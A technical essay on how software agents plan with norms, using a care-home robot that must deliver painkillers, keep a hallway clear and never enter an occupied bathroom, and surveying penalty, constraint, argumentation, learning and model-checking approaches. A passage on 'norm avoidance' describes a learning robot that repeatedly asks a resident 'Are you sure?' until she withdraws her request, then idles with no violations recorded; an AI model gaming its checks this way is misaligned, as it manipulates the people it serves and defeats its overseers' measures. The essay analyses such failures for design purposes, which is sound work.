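A planner is a program that builds new plans from single actions. Given the initial state, the goals, and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects, it searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goals. Because it computes the state after each action, it can also check norms in those states.

Several action sequences usually reach the same goals, so the planner compares their costs. A plan's cost is normally the sum of the costs of its actions, for instance in time or battery charge. A norm can affect the choice as a hard constraint or as a penalty. The planner discards any plan that violates a hard constraint. A penalty adds to the cost of each plan that violates the norm, and the planner may still choose such a plan if the alternatives cost more. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*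 equates hard constraints with regimentation.

In this example, the home penalizes the robot 1 point for each minute that a painkiller is late, 0.4 points for each minute that the hallway is blocked, and 5 points for entering an occupied bathroom. The robot has four plans, all of which get the painkiller to Ann, so only the penalties matter.

| Plan | Ann has her painkiller | Hallway blocked | Cost with P1 as a penalty | Cost with P1 as a constraint |
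|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go into the bathroom | 20:06 | 0 minutes | 5 | not allowed |
| Storeroom, putting the chairs back before going to Ann | 20:19 | 15 minutes | 6 | 6 |
| Storeroom, going to Ann before putting the chairs back | 20:12 | 21 minutes | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Wait for Cora to finish | 20:34 | 0 minutes | 14 | 14 |

With P1 as a penalty, the robot walks in on Cora. With P1 as a constraint, it goes to the storeroom and puts the chairs back before it goes to Ann. Ann would get her painkiller seven minutes earlier if the robot went to her first, but H1 has no reward for early delivery. The planner therefore uses the spare time under the achievement norm to shorten the breach of the maintenance norm.

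Raising the penalty for an intrusion to 7 points would also send the robot to the storeroom. But suppose someone trips over a chair the following week, and the home doubles the penalty for a blocked hallway. The lower-penalty storeroom plan now incurs 12 points, so the robot goes into the bathroom again, although nobody has changed P1. Penalties for other norms do not affect a hard constraint.

If the penalty for an intrusion were higher than the largest possible total of all the other penalties, the robot would behave as if P1 were a constraint, as long as at least one plan complied with P1. If none did, a planner that treated P1 as a hard constraint would find no plan, while one that used the high penalty would still find the least bad plan. This difference matters when a designer makes several norms hard. For example, if H1, H2 and P1 were all constraints, each of the four plans would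 break one of them, so Ann would not get her painkiller, even late.

P1 is the safest of the three norms to make hard, because it bans entering and the robot can always stay outside. H1 and H2 are sometimes impossible to satisfy. For example, if Ben has already left his walking frame in the hallway, no plan can keep the hallway clear from the start. P1 would still need an exception for emergencies.

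### Writing norms into a planning problem

In *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, Panagiotidi (2014) reduces norms to temporal logic formulas and gives them to a planner in two ways. One uses constraints on the path, meaning the whole sequence of states that a plan produces. The other translates the norms into the planning domain description, alongside the facts and actions. Panagiotidi tests both on a scenario based on traffic laws and connects them to agents written in 2APL, the language that N-2APL extends.

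Path constraints suit the distinction between achievement and maintenance norms well. PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems, has had such constraints since its third version. With time in minutes from 20:00, the home's norms could look like this:

```
(always-within 20 (requested ann) (has ann))
(hold-during 0 120 (clear hallway))
(always (not (intruded robot)))
```

The first line requires Ann to have her painkiller within 20 minutes of any moment when her request is open. The second requires a clear hallway from 20:00 to 22:00, and the third forbids intrusions at all times. As written, all three are hard constraints. PDDL also lets a designer mark any of them as a preference and set a penalty for violating it, but violating such a preference counts only once, however long the hallway stays blocked.

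Writing the norms into the domain avoids this problem. For H2, the programmer could add a fact that records whether the norm is in force and a counter that rises by 0.4 for each minute the norm is in force and the hallway is blocked. For H1, a request would add the fact "owed", a delivery would remove it, and passing the deadline would add "overdue". The planner then handles a norm's life cycle like any other change in the world. However, each norm adds facts to every state, so the planner has more to search through.

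*Practical Reasoning with Norms* criticises a 2012 version of Panagiotidi's planner for checking the agent's norms after every action, which requires a lot of computation. The criticism is fair on efficiency, but a maintenance norm can fail after any action, so the planner must check the intermediate states in some way.

The same article describes a planner that compares whole plans. Each goal has a value v and each norm has a penalty c, and the utility of a plan π is

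utility(π) = Σ v(g) − Σ c(n)

The first sum covers the goals the plan achieves, and the second covers the norms it violates. The planner is an answer set program, and the article proves that its solutions are exactly the valid plans.

In its example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 points and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. One norm is

⟨f, detectShock, buildShelter, 3, 5⟩

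Here f stands for "forbidden". After detecting a shock, the agent must not start building a shelter for 3 time units, and a violation costs 5 points. The other norm obliges the agent to stop the water supply within 2 time units of detecting poison in it, and a violation costs 10. The article compares three plans:

| Goals achieved | Violations | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| hospital | none | 25 |
| hospital and camp | the shelter ban, twice | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
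| hospital and camp | none | 25 + 18 = 43 |

The agent picks the third plan. If that plan were unavailable, the agent would violate the ban twice, because the camp is worth more than the two penalties.

The care robot's norms fit this planner less well. Every goal is an achievement goal and every norm is about an action, so the planner can't express H2. A prohibition also lasts for a fixed time after the action that triggers it. If the robot noticed Cora going into the bathroom at 20:00 and the prohibition lasted 30 minutes, it would expire at 20:30 even if she were still in the bath. The article leaves norms about states, and norms that end when a state is reached, to future work.

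Another problem is that an agent can avoid triggering a norm. Detecting poison is one of the agent's own actions, and neither goal requires it, so an agent that never tests the water never has to stop the supply. Similarly, a robot that maximised this utility could avoid H1 by not listening for requests.

*Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, by Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues, takes a less ambitious approach, using norms to decide how an agent carries out a stored plan. The plan is a tree in which some groups of steps are all required and others are alternatives. Its actions contain variables, such as the place where a team is to build a refugee camp. An obligation limits the values of an action's variables if the agent performs the action, but does not require the agent to perform it. For example, an obligation could make the robot use a particular door whenever it delivered a painkiller,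 but could not make it deliver one.

Their test, in which an agent clears bombs from a grid, shows what can go wrong with hard constraints. The agent gains 10 points for exploding a bomb and 5 for picking one up. It loses 100 for an explosion too close to itself, and 1 for moving onto a square with a dangerous bomb. When dangerous bombs surround it, an agent that must comply with every norm never moves. An agent that may violate norms steps onto one of the dangerous squares, explodes the bomb on the opposite side from two squares away, and can then continue. Oren and colleagues can turn the second agent into the first by changing one line of the algorithm.

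The gain across random grids was small because the two agents behaved differently only when bombs had trapped them. Both took about 13 seconds to choose each action on a 2.4 GHz computer, since the program evaluates every possible way of carrying out the plan. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially. But the algorithm keeps the best solution found so far, so a robot that needs to act sooner could stop the search early and use that solution.

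### Maintenance goals and reasons for a plan

A utility of 33 does not tell a nurse why there are chairs in the hallway. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms*, replace the points with arguments that a person can follow, and they add maintenance goals. Each such goal consists of a requirement, a start and an end. H2 would be

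(clear(hallway), 20:00, 22:00)

H1 can be a goal whose start and end are both 20:20. Once the robot has delivered a painkiller, it stays true that it has done so, so an earlier delivery also counts. Shams and colleagues do not include goals of the form "at some point before 20:20". A plan that misses such a goal leaves it unsatisfied at every moment before the deadline, possibly for a different reason each time, so there may be no single explanation.

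For each plan, the agent builds a set of arguments and decides which of them attack each other:

1. One argument says that the agent should carry out the plan.
2. Each goal that at least one plan can satisfy has an argument, which attacks the plan if the plan does not satisfy the goal.
3. Each norm that the plan triggers has an argument, which attacks the plan if the plan violates the norm.
4. Goals and norms that conflict attack each other. If the agent ranks one above the other, only the higher-ranked one's attack succeeds.

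A plan is justified if its argument belongs to a set whose members do not attack each other and together attack every outside argument that attacks any of them. Violating a norm can therefore be justified if complying would have hindered something else that mattered.

The example is another earthquake. The hospital must have medics, medicine and water from time 5 to time 8, and the camp must be ready at time 15. Three norms apply: the shelter ban forbids building the shelter soon after a shock, the water duty requires the agent to cut off contaminated water, and the water ban forbids cutting off the water soon after building the shelter.

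| Plan | Hospital | Camp | Norms violated | Justified, according to the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | water ban | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | water duty and water ban | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | none | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | water duty and water ban | no |

The agent compares justified plans first by the goals they satisfy and then by the norms they violate. It picks plan 1, which satisfies more goals than plan 3 and violates fewer norms than plan 2. Shams and colleagues report that only plan 3 remains justified if the agent ranks the water ban above the hospital.

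That last result does not follow from their definitions. The water ban forbids cutting off the water, and the hospital needs water, so the two do not conflict. In plan 1, the water ban conflicts with the water duty, which requires the agent to cut off the water during the same period. Ranking the ban above the hospital would therefore leave plan 1 justified. To rule out plan 1, the agent would have to rank the ban above the duty.

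The definitions also miss some conflicts. Two goals conflict only if their requirements contradict each other during overlapping periods. "Ann has her painkiller" does not contradict "the hallway is clear", so the framework would find no conflict between H1 and H2, even though the chairs have to go somewhere. H2 would attack the storeroom plan, and H1 could not defend it. Shams and colleagues leave conflicts caused by plans' side effects to future work, so for now a programmer would have to declare them by hand.

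The framework also cannot distinguish between the two storeroom plans. Both fail to keep the hallway clear from 20:00 to 22:00, and a maintenance goal is either satisfied or not, so blocking the hallway for 15 minutes counts the same as blocking it for 21. To get both explanations and short blockages, a home could use arguments to decide which kinds of plan are acceptable and per-minute penalties to choose among them.

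By default, a justified plan that satisfies more goals beats one that violates fewer norms, but designers can reverse this order. The home could also rank P1 above every goal and every other norm. No argument could then defend a plan that violates P1, so P1 would work like a hard constraint.

### Agents that learn the norms they plan with

All these planners start from norms that somebody has written down. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that infer norms from the behaviour of others and then plan with them. In the simulation, agents collect apples for reward, and pollution in a river slows the apples' growth. One norm prohibits taking apples from another agent's territory. Another obliges cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps whenever it is more than 30% dirty.

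Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan describe the prohibitions as maintenance norms and the obligations as achievement norms, and the agents plan differently for each. Normally, an agent maximises its reward minus the penalties for violating prohibitions, and ignores obligations that might arise later. When an event triggers an obligation, the agent switches to a second mode, in which its goal is to fulfil that obligation. Violating prohibitions still carries a penalty in this mode. If several obligations are pending, the agent handles them in the order they arose.

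With the two modes, the agent doesn't have to plan for every obligation that might come up, but the queue ignores deadlines. Suppose the robot is busy until minute 5. The hallway became blocked at minute 0, and the robot has until minute 30 to clear it, which takes 15 minutes. Ann asked for her painkiller at minute 2, and the robot has until minute 22 to bring it, which takes 10 minutes. If the robot handles the tasks in order of arrival, it clears the hallway by minute 20 and reaches Ann at minute 30, eight minutes late. If it handled them in order of deadline, it would reach Ann at minute 15 and clear the hallway by minute 30, meeting both deadlines.

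The prohibitions are also narrower than H2. As in N-2APL, they cover only what the agent brings about, so Ben's frame would not count as a violation by the robot. Because fulfilling an obligation earns only 1 point, an agent would generally leave an obligation unfulfilled rather than break a prohibition with a penalty above 1 point. This priority is right for P1 and Ann's painkiller, but the designer should choose it deliberately.

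In the learning tests, a newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five norms and had to pick these out of 68 candidates. After 300 steps, it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. Some of the false norms concerned situations that the experienced agents never got into. For example, the cleaners never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so the newcomer concluded that nobody was allowed to move when it was that dirty. A robot that watched nurses might similarly conclude that nobody may play cards after supper, when the nurses are just busy then.

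Achievement norms were harder to pass on than maintenance norms. In another test, new agents regularly replaced old ones and had to learn the norms from those who remained. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The agents collectively forgot the obligations, and lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably prevent this. Obligations applied only to certain roles, so newcomers saw fewer examples. An obligation such as cleaning a river also requires an agent to keep working until the task is done, while a prohibition can be followed one step at a time. The agents chose afresh every 10 steps which uncertain norms to follow, and they abandoned a half-finished task if they did not choose its obligation again.

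### Learning to expect violations

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The simplest way to add norms is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, but a large enough reward can then outweigh the penalty. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* avoids this by building on an agent designed by Neufeld. For each action in each state, this agent learns separate estimates of the reward and the number of violations it can expect from then on.

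The agent discards every action whose expected violations exceed a threshold, then picks the most rewarding of the rest. If no action passes, it keeps those with the fewest expected violations. A high reward therefore cannot justify exceeding the threshold, but the agent always has an action available, unlike the trapped bomb-clearing agent.

However, counting violations can make a maintenance norm outweigh P1 simply because the care robot can violate it for longer. If the robot makes a decision every minute and every violation counts as one, walking in on Cora is a single violation, while blocking the hallway for 15 minutes is 15. The selection rule accepts any number of estimates in order of priority, so the home could give P1 its own estimate, with a strict threshold, and place it ahead of the others.

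Neufeld's agent detects violations from labels on the state it has just entered. Labels such as "hallway blocked" are enough for H2, but for H1 the state must also contain a timer.

The Pinocchio thesis adds a supervisor made up of models of those with a stake in the agent's behaviour, such as its user, its manufacturer and the law. These models generate arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. In the care home, a model of the nurse could generate the argument that P1 doesn't apply when Cora has called for help. If that argument stands, going in does not count as a violation. The thesis tests this on a simulated taxi, with norms such as a ban on speeding.

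A learning agent can exploit the exceptions to a norm, for instance by bringing about the circumstances that excuse it from the norm. The thesis calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designer wanted. H1 lapses if Ann withdraws her request. A robot that learned by trial and error might discover that she withdraws it if asked "Are you sure?" often enough, and that it can then stay at its charging station with no violations recorded.

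## Making sure that prohibitions are never broken

Most norm-aware agents can break a prohibition on purpose if something else ranks higher. This is reasonable when the result is a hallway blocked for a few minutes. But P1, the ban on entering an occupied bathroom, must never be broken.

### How high P1 must rank

Suppose the bathroom has two doors, and the shortest way from the medicine cabinet to Ann's room leads through it. Ann asks for a painkiller, which the robot must bring within 20 minutes. The robot has a four-minute plan that takes this route. Cora is in the bath, so the plan's effects include intruded(bathroom), which P1 forbids. The delivery has a priority of 9.

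In N-2APL, the language of Alechina and colleagues, a prohibition takes its priority from the sanction for breaking it. The scheduler's printed algorithm keeps a plan π only if π meets its deadline and

pr(π) ≥ pr(p) for every prohibition p that π violates

| Priority of P1 | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 ≥ 10 is false | the robot drops the plan |
| 9 | 9 ≥ 9 is true | the robot goes through the bathroom |
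| 8 | 9 ≥ 8 is true | the robot goes through the bathroom |

A tie therefore goes against Cora, so P1 must rank strictly above every goal, including obligations that nobody has issued yet. If the home later gives late insulin a priority of 11, the robot will walk through the bathroom to deliver it.

Alechina and colleagues call an agent "social" if it ranks all its obligations above its own goals, and "selfish" if it does the reverse. Making the robot social would not protect Cora, because H1 is also an obligation, so a social robot can still break P1 to deliver medicine.

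The formal definition behind the algorithm protects her even less, because its three feasibility tests don't check for prohibitions. A prohibition of the same or higher priority allows the agent to leave a plan out, but does not require it to. Suppose P1 has priority 10 and the bathroom route is the robot's only candidate plan. The empty set is preference-maximal because the robot is allowed to omit the route. The set containing the route is also preference-maximal, because it is feasible and omits nothing.

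N-2APL's guarantee of a preference-maximal set therefore doesn't rule out a robot walking in on Cora. Her protection comes from the priority test in the algorithm, and a programmer who substituted another scheduler that also produced preference-maximal sets could remove that protection without noticing. The definition of a preference-maximal set needs a fourth test, which requires that no plan in the set violate a prohibition that has higher priority than the plan.

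A prohibition that ranks below the goal has no influence, even when another plan would reach the same goal in time without breaking it. Suppose P1 is at 8 and the robot also has a 12-minute route along the hallway. The hallway and bathroom routes both have priority 9 and both fit into the 20 minutes, so the scheduler keeps both. The order in which it considers them determines which one runs first.

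### Top rank, removed plans and gates

If P1 has the top rank, N-2APL's strict ranking prevents any number of late painkillers from justifying entry. In a planner that sums penalties, the total penalty for late painkillers can exceed the penalty for entering.

The programmer could instead remove the plans or actions that would break a prohibition, so that the robot never has to decide whether to comply. Normative AgentSpeak(L) does this by suppressing plans in the library. Yan and colleagues describe a similar filter in NoA, an architecture whose agents exclude every action that would violate a norm they have adopted. An extension of NoA only marks such actions and lets the agent decide whether to take them, so it no longer guarantees compliance.

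Regimentation can also work from outside the agent. Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues (2009), in *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, place a gate in front of every action, which blocks the action if the resulting facts would match a forbidden pattern. For P1, the rule could be

in(robot, bathroom), occupied(bathroom) => viol⊥

where viol⊥ is the violation mark that must never become true.

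Aştefănoaei and colleagues compare four schedules for monitoring and sanctioning. In the strictest, the system looks for violations after every action. In the loosest, monitoring runs separately, so a robot could enter and leave the bathroom between checks, just as someone could take an item from a shop without cameras and return it before anyone checks. All four schedules, however, test every action before allowing it.

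None of the three remedies is complete:

| | Top rank | Removed plans | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects that nobody listed | the scheduler misses them | the agent keeps plans that it does not know to be harmful | the system miscalculates the result of the action |
| Acts of other agents | Cora can enter after the robot has chosen its plan | the robot may already be inside when she enters | the gate may stop Cora instead of the robot |
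| Plans already under way | a new prohibition has no effect until the next scheduling | a plan that the robot has already adopted may continue | the gate stops the plan, possibly halfway through |
| Two prohibitions that clash | the robot may do nothing | no plan may be left | no action may get through |

N-2APL programmers can easily overlook the problem with plans under way. The agent stores a prohibition when it arrives, but the language's rules call the scheduler only when the agent adopts a new plan. If the home first issues P1 while the robot is on its way to the bathroom, the robot keeps going until another request triggers rescheduling. The programmer should run the scheduler whenever a prohibition arrives. Even then, dropping a plan leaves the robot where it is, so it also needs a plan for getting out.

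The gate can stop the wrong person because its rule refers only to facts, not to who brings them about. Suppose Cora is also an agent in the program and heads for the bathroom while the robot is mopping it. Her next step would produce the forbidden state, so the system blocks her. With an electronic lock, the door would stay shut until the robot had finished. The programmer can avoid this by instead forbidding the fact intruded(bathroom), which only the robot's action produces.

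There is also a small gap in how the system enforces prohibitions. It checks the facts that result from an action before it applies sanctions, but sanctions add facts of their own. Suppose one rule keeps suspended robots out of residents' rooms, and the sanction for spilling tea is suspension. If a robot spills tea in Ann's room, the action passes the check, and the sanction then leaves a suspended robot in her room, which the rule prohibits. To prevent this, the system would have to check the facts again after each sanction.

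Two prohibitions can clash even if each is easy to keep on its own. Suppose the home forbids the robot to be in an occupied bathroom and also forbids it to leave a resident alone with a wet floor. Cora walks in while the robot is mopping. Staying now breaks the first rule and leaving breaks the second, so the gate blocks every action and the robot freezes. In N-2APL, where prohibitions cover only the effects of the robot's plans, standing still breaks neither rule, and the robot stays put if the rule about wet floors outranks its goal of leaving. Forbidding the robot to enter an occupied bathroom, rather than to be in one, avoids the clash, because the room was empty when the robot went in.

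### Why stopping is not enough

A robot can obey any ban on its own actions by doing nothing. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2013) therefore ask in *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* what else compliance should require. They consider agents that encounter norms their programmers didn't know about. For example, a rescue robot might join a team in which everyone must report a room as searched before moving to the next.

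One way to prevent violations is to put a layer between the agent's program and its actions. At each step, the layer lets through only actions that satisfy the norms. It can also insert an action that the norms require but the program would not have chosen. If no possible action satisfies the norms, the agent stops.

A run is *weakly compliant* if every step the agent takes satisfies the norms. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that all runs under their layer are weakly compliant, because the agent stops before it would break a norm. They acknowledge that this proves little by itself, since an agent that never did anything would also comply. They therefore also show that the layer leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged when there are no norms.

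Two years later, van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, argue that weak compliance does not match what people mean by following a norm. In their example, a patient's family requires a robot in a care facility to leave the room as soon as they come in, and the physician requires it to hold a device as soon as he or she asks. The family comes in just as the physician asks. The robot stops, which makes it weakly compliant, but it has neither left the room nor held the device. The family and the physician would each say it had broken their norm.

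*Strong compliance* matches the judgments of the family and the physician. It is defined over infinite runs, so a run no longer ends when the agent stops. An agent without a permitted action repeats a special action called "stop" forever, and the norms apply to those steps too. An agent is strongly compliant if it has at least one run and every step of every run satisfies the norms. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues distinguish "stop" from "wait", in which the agent stands still because the norms allow it to, as when it waits outside the bathroom rather than giving up.

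P1 and H1 show the difference. Let each step last five minutes, let ○ mean "in the next state", and let done(a) mean that the robot has just carried out action a. P1 becomes

occupied → ○¬done(enter)

The language used by van Riemsdijk and colleagues has no rule for "at some point in the future", but a programmer can spell out a deadline that is a fixed number of steps away. For a request at 15:00 and a deadline of 15:20, H1 becomes four rules:

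request → ○(w₁ ∨ done(deliver))

w₁ → ○(w₂ ∨ done(deliver))

w₂ → ○(w₃ ∨ done(deliver))

w₃ → ○done(deliver)

The markers w₁, w₂ and w₃ mean "still waiting". Suppose the only painkillers are on the bathroom shelf and Cora stays in the bath until 15:30. The robot may wait at 15:05, 15:10 and 15:15, because a marker satisfies the rule each time. At 15:20 only a delivery satisfies the rule, and the robot has nothing to deliver, so it stops. The robot has satisfied P1, since it has not entered the bathroom, but it has failed H1, because the last rule required a delivery. It is weakly compliant with both norms and strongly compliant only with P1.

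No robot could have satisfied both norms that afternoon. But a robot could fail even if there were a spare packet in the kitchen, because the layer checks only one step ahead and every wait is permissible when the robot makes it. Unless the robot's own program sends it to the kitchen in time, it will still be at its charging station when the last rule takes effect.

The 2013 paper considers two strategies for when to perform the actions that norms require. A lazy agent puts them off until the last moment, and a greedy agent does them first. Either strategy can fail even when a compliant run exists. A lazy robot may run out of time. A greedy robot may hurry to Ann's room and then find that it must not cross the freshly washed hallway, although it could have done its other work first and reached her later.

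### When compliance can be guaranteed

No layer can make every agent strongly compliant with every set of norms, because some norms contradict each other and some require what an agent cannot do. In the 2015 paper, van Riemsdijk and colleagues locate the failures exactly. A state is in conflict if every way forward has at least one of these faults:

- The norms require an action that the agent cannot carry out.
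- The norms require an action that another norm forbids.
- The norms require two actions at once.

An agent is strongly compliant if and only if none of its runs reaches a state in conflict. A state free of conflict always has a permitted step, and the layer takes one. In a state in conflict, the agent can only stop, which breaks a norm.

Some sets of norms never lead to conflict:

1. **Bans on the next action.** Every agent can keep any number of these, because it can always wait and the norms cannot forbid waiting.
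2. **Duties to act in the next step.** Every agent can keep these if it is able to act whenever a duty applies and no two duties apply at once.
3. **Norms about order**, such as "knock before entering". Every agent can keep these too, though perhaps by waiting for ever and never entering.

P1 is a ban on the next action, so a robot whose norms are all like P1 can keep them all. H1 does not meet the conditions for duties, because the robot cannot always get a painkiller. The guarantees also no longer apply when a designer mixes norms from different groups. For example, if Ben is in the bathroom and must have his tablets immediately, a duty to take them to him conflicts with P1, although the robot could always keep either norm on its own.

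Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also give a test for a whole set of norms. They combine the norms with some basic facts about actions, such as that an agent does one thing at a time and that waiting changes nothing in the environment. If the resulting formula is unsatisfiable, no agent can be strongly compliant. A satisfiable formula only shows that some agent in some environment can be. The family's and physician's norms pass, since in some environments the two never need the robot at the same time.

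If P1 blocks every action that the robot's program proposes, the layer can also produce odd behavior, because the 2015 rules allow any permitted action instead. The robot could wait, or it could wander into Ben's room. A programmer should restrict the replacement to waiting unless a norm requires something else. The framework leaves out other agents, so its guarantee for P1 does not cover cases where Cora enters between the robot's check and its next step.

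### Checking every run in advance

A model checker is a program that searches all the runs a model of a system allows and reports whether any of them breaks a given property. If one does, the checker can usually show it as a counterexample. Model checking covers every evening in the home that the model can produce, while testing covers only some.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, start with a model of what the agents can physically do and then add norms to it. When a run violates a norm, the update marks the state with the sanction. Regimented norms have a special mark, and the update deletes every run that contains it. They assume that some runs remain. Without this assumption, regimentation could delete every run, and any statement about "all runs" would then be true only because there were no runs.

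Their logic describes runs with a limited number of sanctions. The formula E^≤Z F φ means "there is a run on which φ becomes true at some point and the sanctions amount to at most Z". The home could check two properties:

¬E^≤∞ F san_P1

E^≤0 F has(Ann, m)

The first formula allows any number of sanctions (∞). If it is true, the mark for breaking P1 never appears, so no run breaks P1. The second is true if Ann can get her medicine on some run without any sanctions.

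The home needs both checks, because a robot that never moves passes the first. Aştefănoaei and colleagues found the same problem in their example of a train passenger, whose program was to go onto the platform and board the train. They used Maude, a tool that can run and check the same description of a system. Without a regimentation rule, the checker found a run in which the passenger boards without a ticket. After they added the rule, it confirmed that nobody is ever on the train without one. But the passenger's program did not include buying a ticket, so the passenger could not board or do anything else, and the system deadlocked. Checking only the prohibition would not have revealed the deadlock.

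The second formula means only that at least one run is good. To show that Ann's medicine is on time in every run, the home would also have to check that the mark for breaking H1 never appears.

For several agents, Alechina and colleagues use a version of the logic that can express whether a group has a strategy that works whatever the others do. If P1 forbids the robot to be in an occupied bathroom, the robot's only safe strategy is never to go in, even to clean, since Cora might come in at any time. If P1 forbids only entering an occupied bathroom, the robot can clean as long as it first checks that the bathroom is empty. The model must still specify what happens when Cora and the robot arrive in the same step, because all agents move simultaneously.

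Checking is PSPACE-complete for one agent, and every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. For several agents, the problem is also in PSPACE. These bounds are relative to the number of states in the model, which grows quickly with the number of facts it includes. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the home give over a million possible states, and thirty give over a billion.

Part of the difficulty comes from conditional norms, because whether a state violates one can depend on how the run reached that state. The hardness proof uses only conditional prohibitions. Each run first assigns "true" or "false" to every variable in a logical formula and later has to evaluate the formula. Contradicting an earlier assignment violates a prohibition, so the prohibitions serve as a memory of the assignments.

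The checker can verify P1 faster if the model records intruded(bathroom) as a fact. It then only has to search the reachable states for one that contains this fact, which takes time proportional to the size of the model. This is a good reason to state important prohibitions in the form "this fact never becomes true".

A proof of this kind applies only to the model of the building. If the programmer assumes that the door sensor is always right, the checker will show only that the robot never walks in on Cora when the sensor works perfectly. It is better to model a sensor that can fail. The check will then probably fail, with a counterexample in which the sensor wrongly reports an empty room and the robot goes in. The programmer might then make the robot knock and wait for an answer, and run the check again.

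### Whether the robot should ever be able to break P1

Some researchers think making violations impossible is usually a mistake. Winikoff and colleagues argue that norms are useful because they are flexible. Agents mostly obey them, which makes behaviour predictable, but can break them when obeying would have unacceptable consequences. Their best example is the COVID lockdowns, when some people went out despite a complete ban because they felt they needed to see their families. A rule that nobody could break would have kept them at home whatever the circumstances.

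Yan and colleagues object to the loss of autonomy and add that a central authority for enforcing norms becomes impractical in large, distributed systems. Neither objection matters much in a home with one robot and one bathroom door. The point about consequences does matter there, because a robot that can't enter will leave Cora on the floor after a fall.

The same bathroom on an ordinary evening is the best example in favor of an absolute norm. There is nearly always some reason to go in, such as a painkiller on the shelf, a missing towel or a puddle by the door. A robot that is allowed to weigh P1 against such reasons has to get its priorities and beliefs right every time, and if it gets them wrong once, nothing restores Cora's privacy. She also can't inspect how the robot ranks its goals, so she can rely on it never coming in, but hardly on it coming in only when something outranks her.

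The lockdown example also shows a risk of letting agents break norms. The people who went out decided for themselves that their visit was important enough, and a lockdown fails if many people decide that. Violable norms work well when agents judge their own case soberly and a mistake does little harm. Neither condition holds for P1, but most breaches of H2 and H3 do little harm. The robot should be able to leave boxes in the hallway for a while if Ann needs her medicine.

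The home can handle Cora's fall by writing an exception into P1, without giving the robot general discretion. P1 could read "never enter an occupied bathroom, unless the person inside has called for help or has not answered two knocks a minute apart". The norm is still absolute, but it covers fewer cases, and a model checker can confirm that the robot enters only in the cases listed. In N-2APL, the programmer could get much the same result by giving the rescue goal a priority of 11, P1 a priority of 10, and everything else 9 or less.

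An exception helps only in situations that somebody anticipated. Cora might call out that she is fine while smoke drifts under the door. For such cases, the home could let a nurse unlock the bathroom for the robot remotely, if a nurse is available. The exception can also let the robot in unnecessarily. If Cora takes out her hearing aids to bathe, the robot will enter after two unanswered knocks even though she is well. The home should ask her whether she would rather risk that or risk lying on the floor until a nurse arrives.
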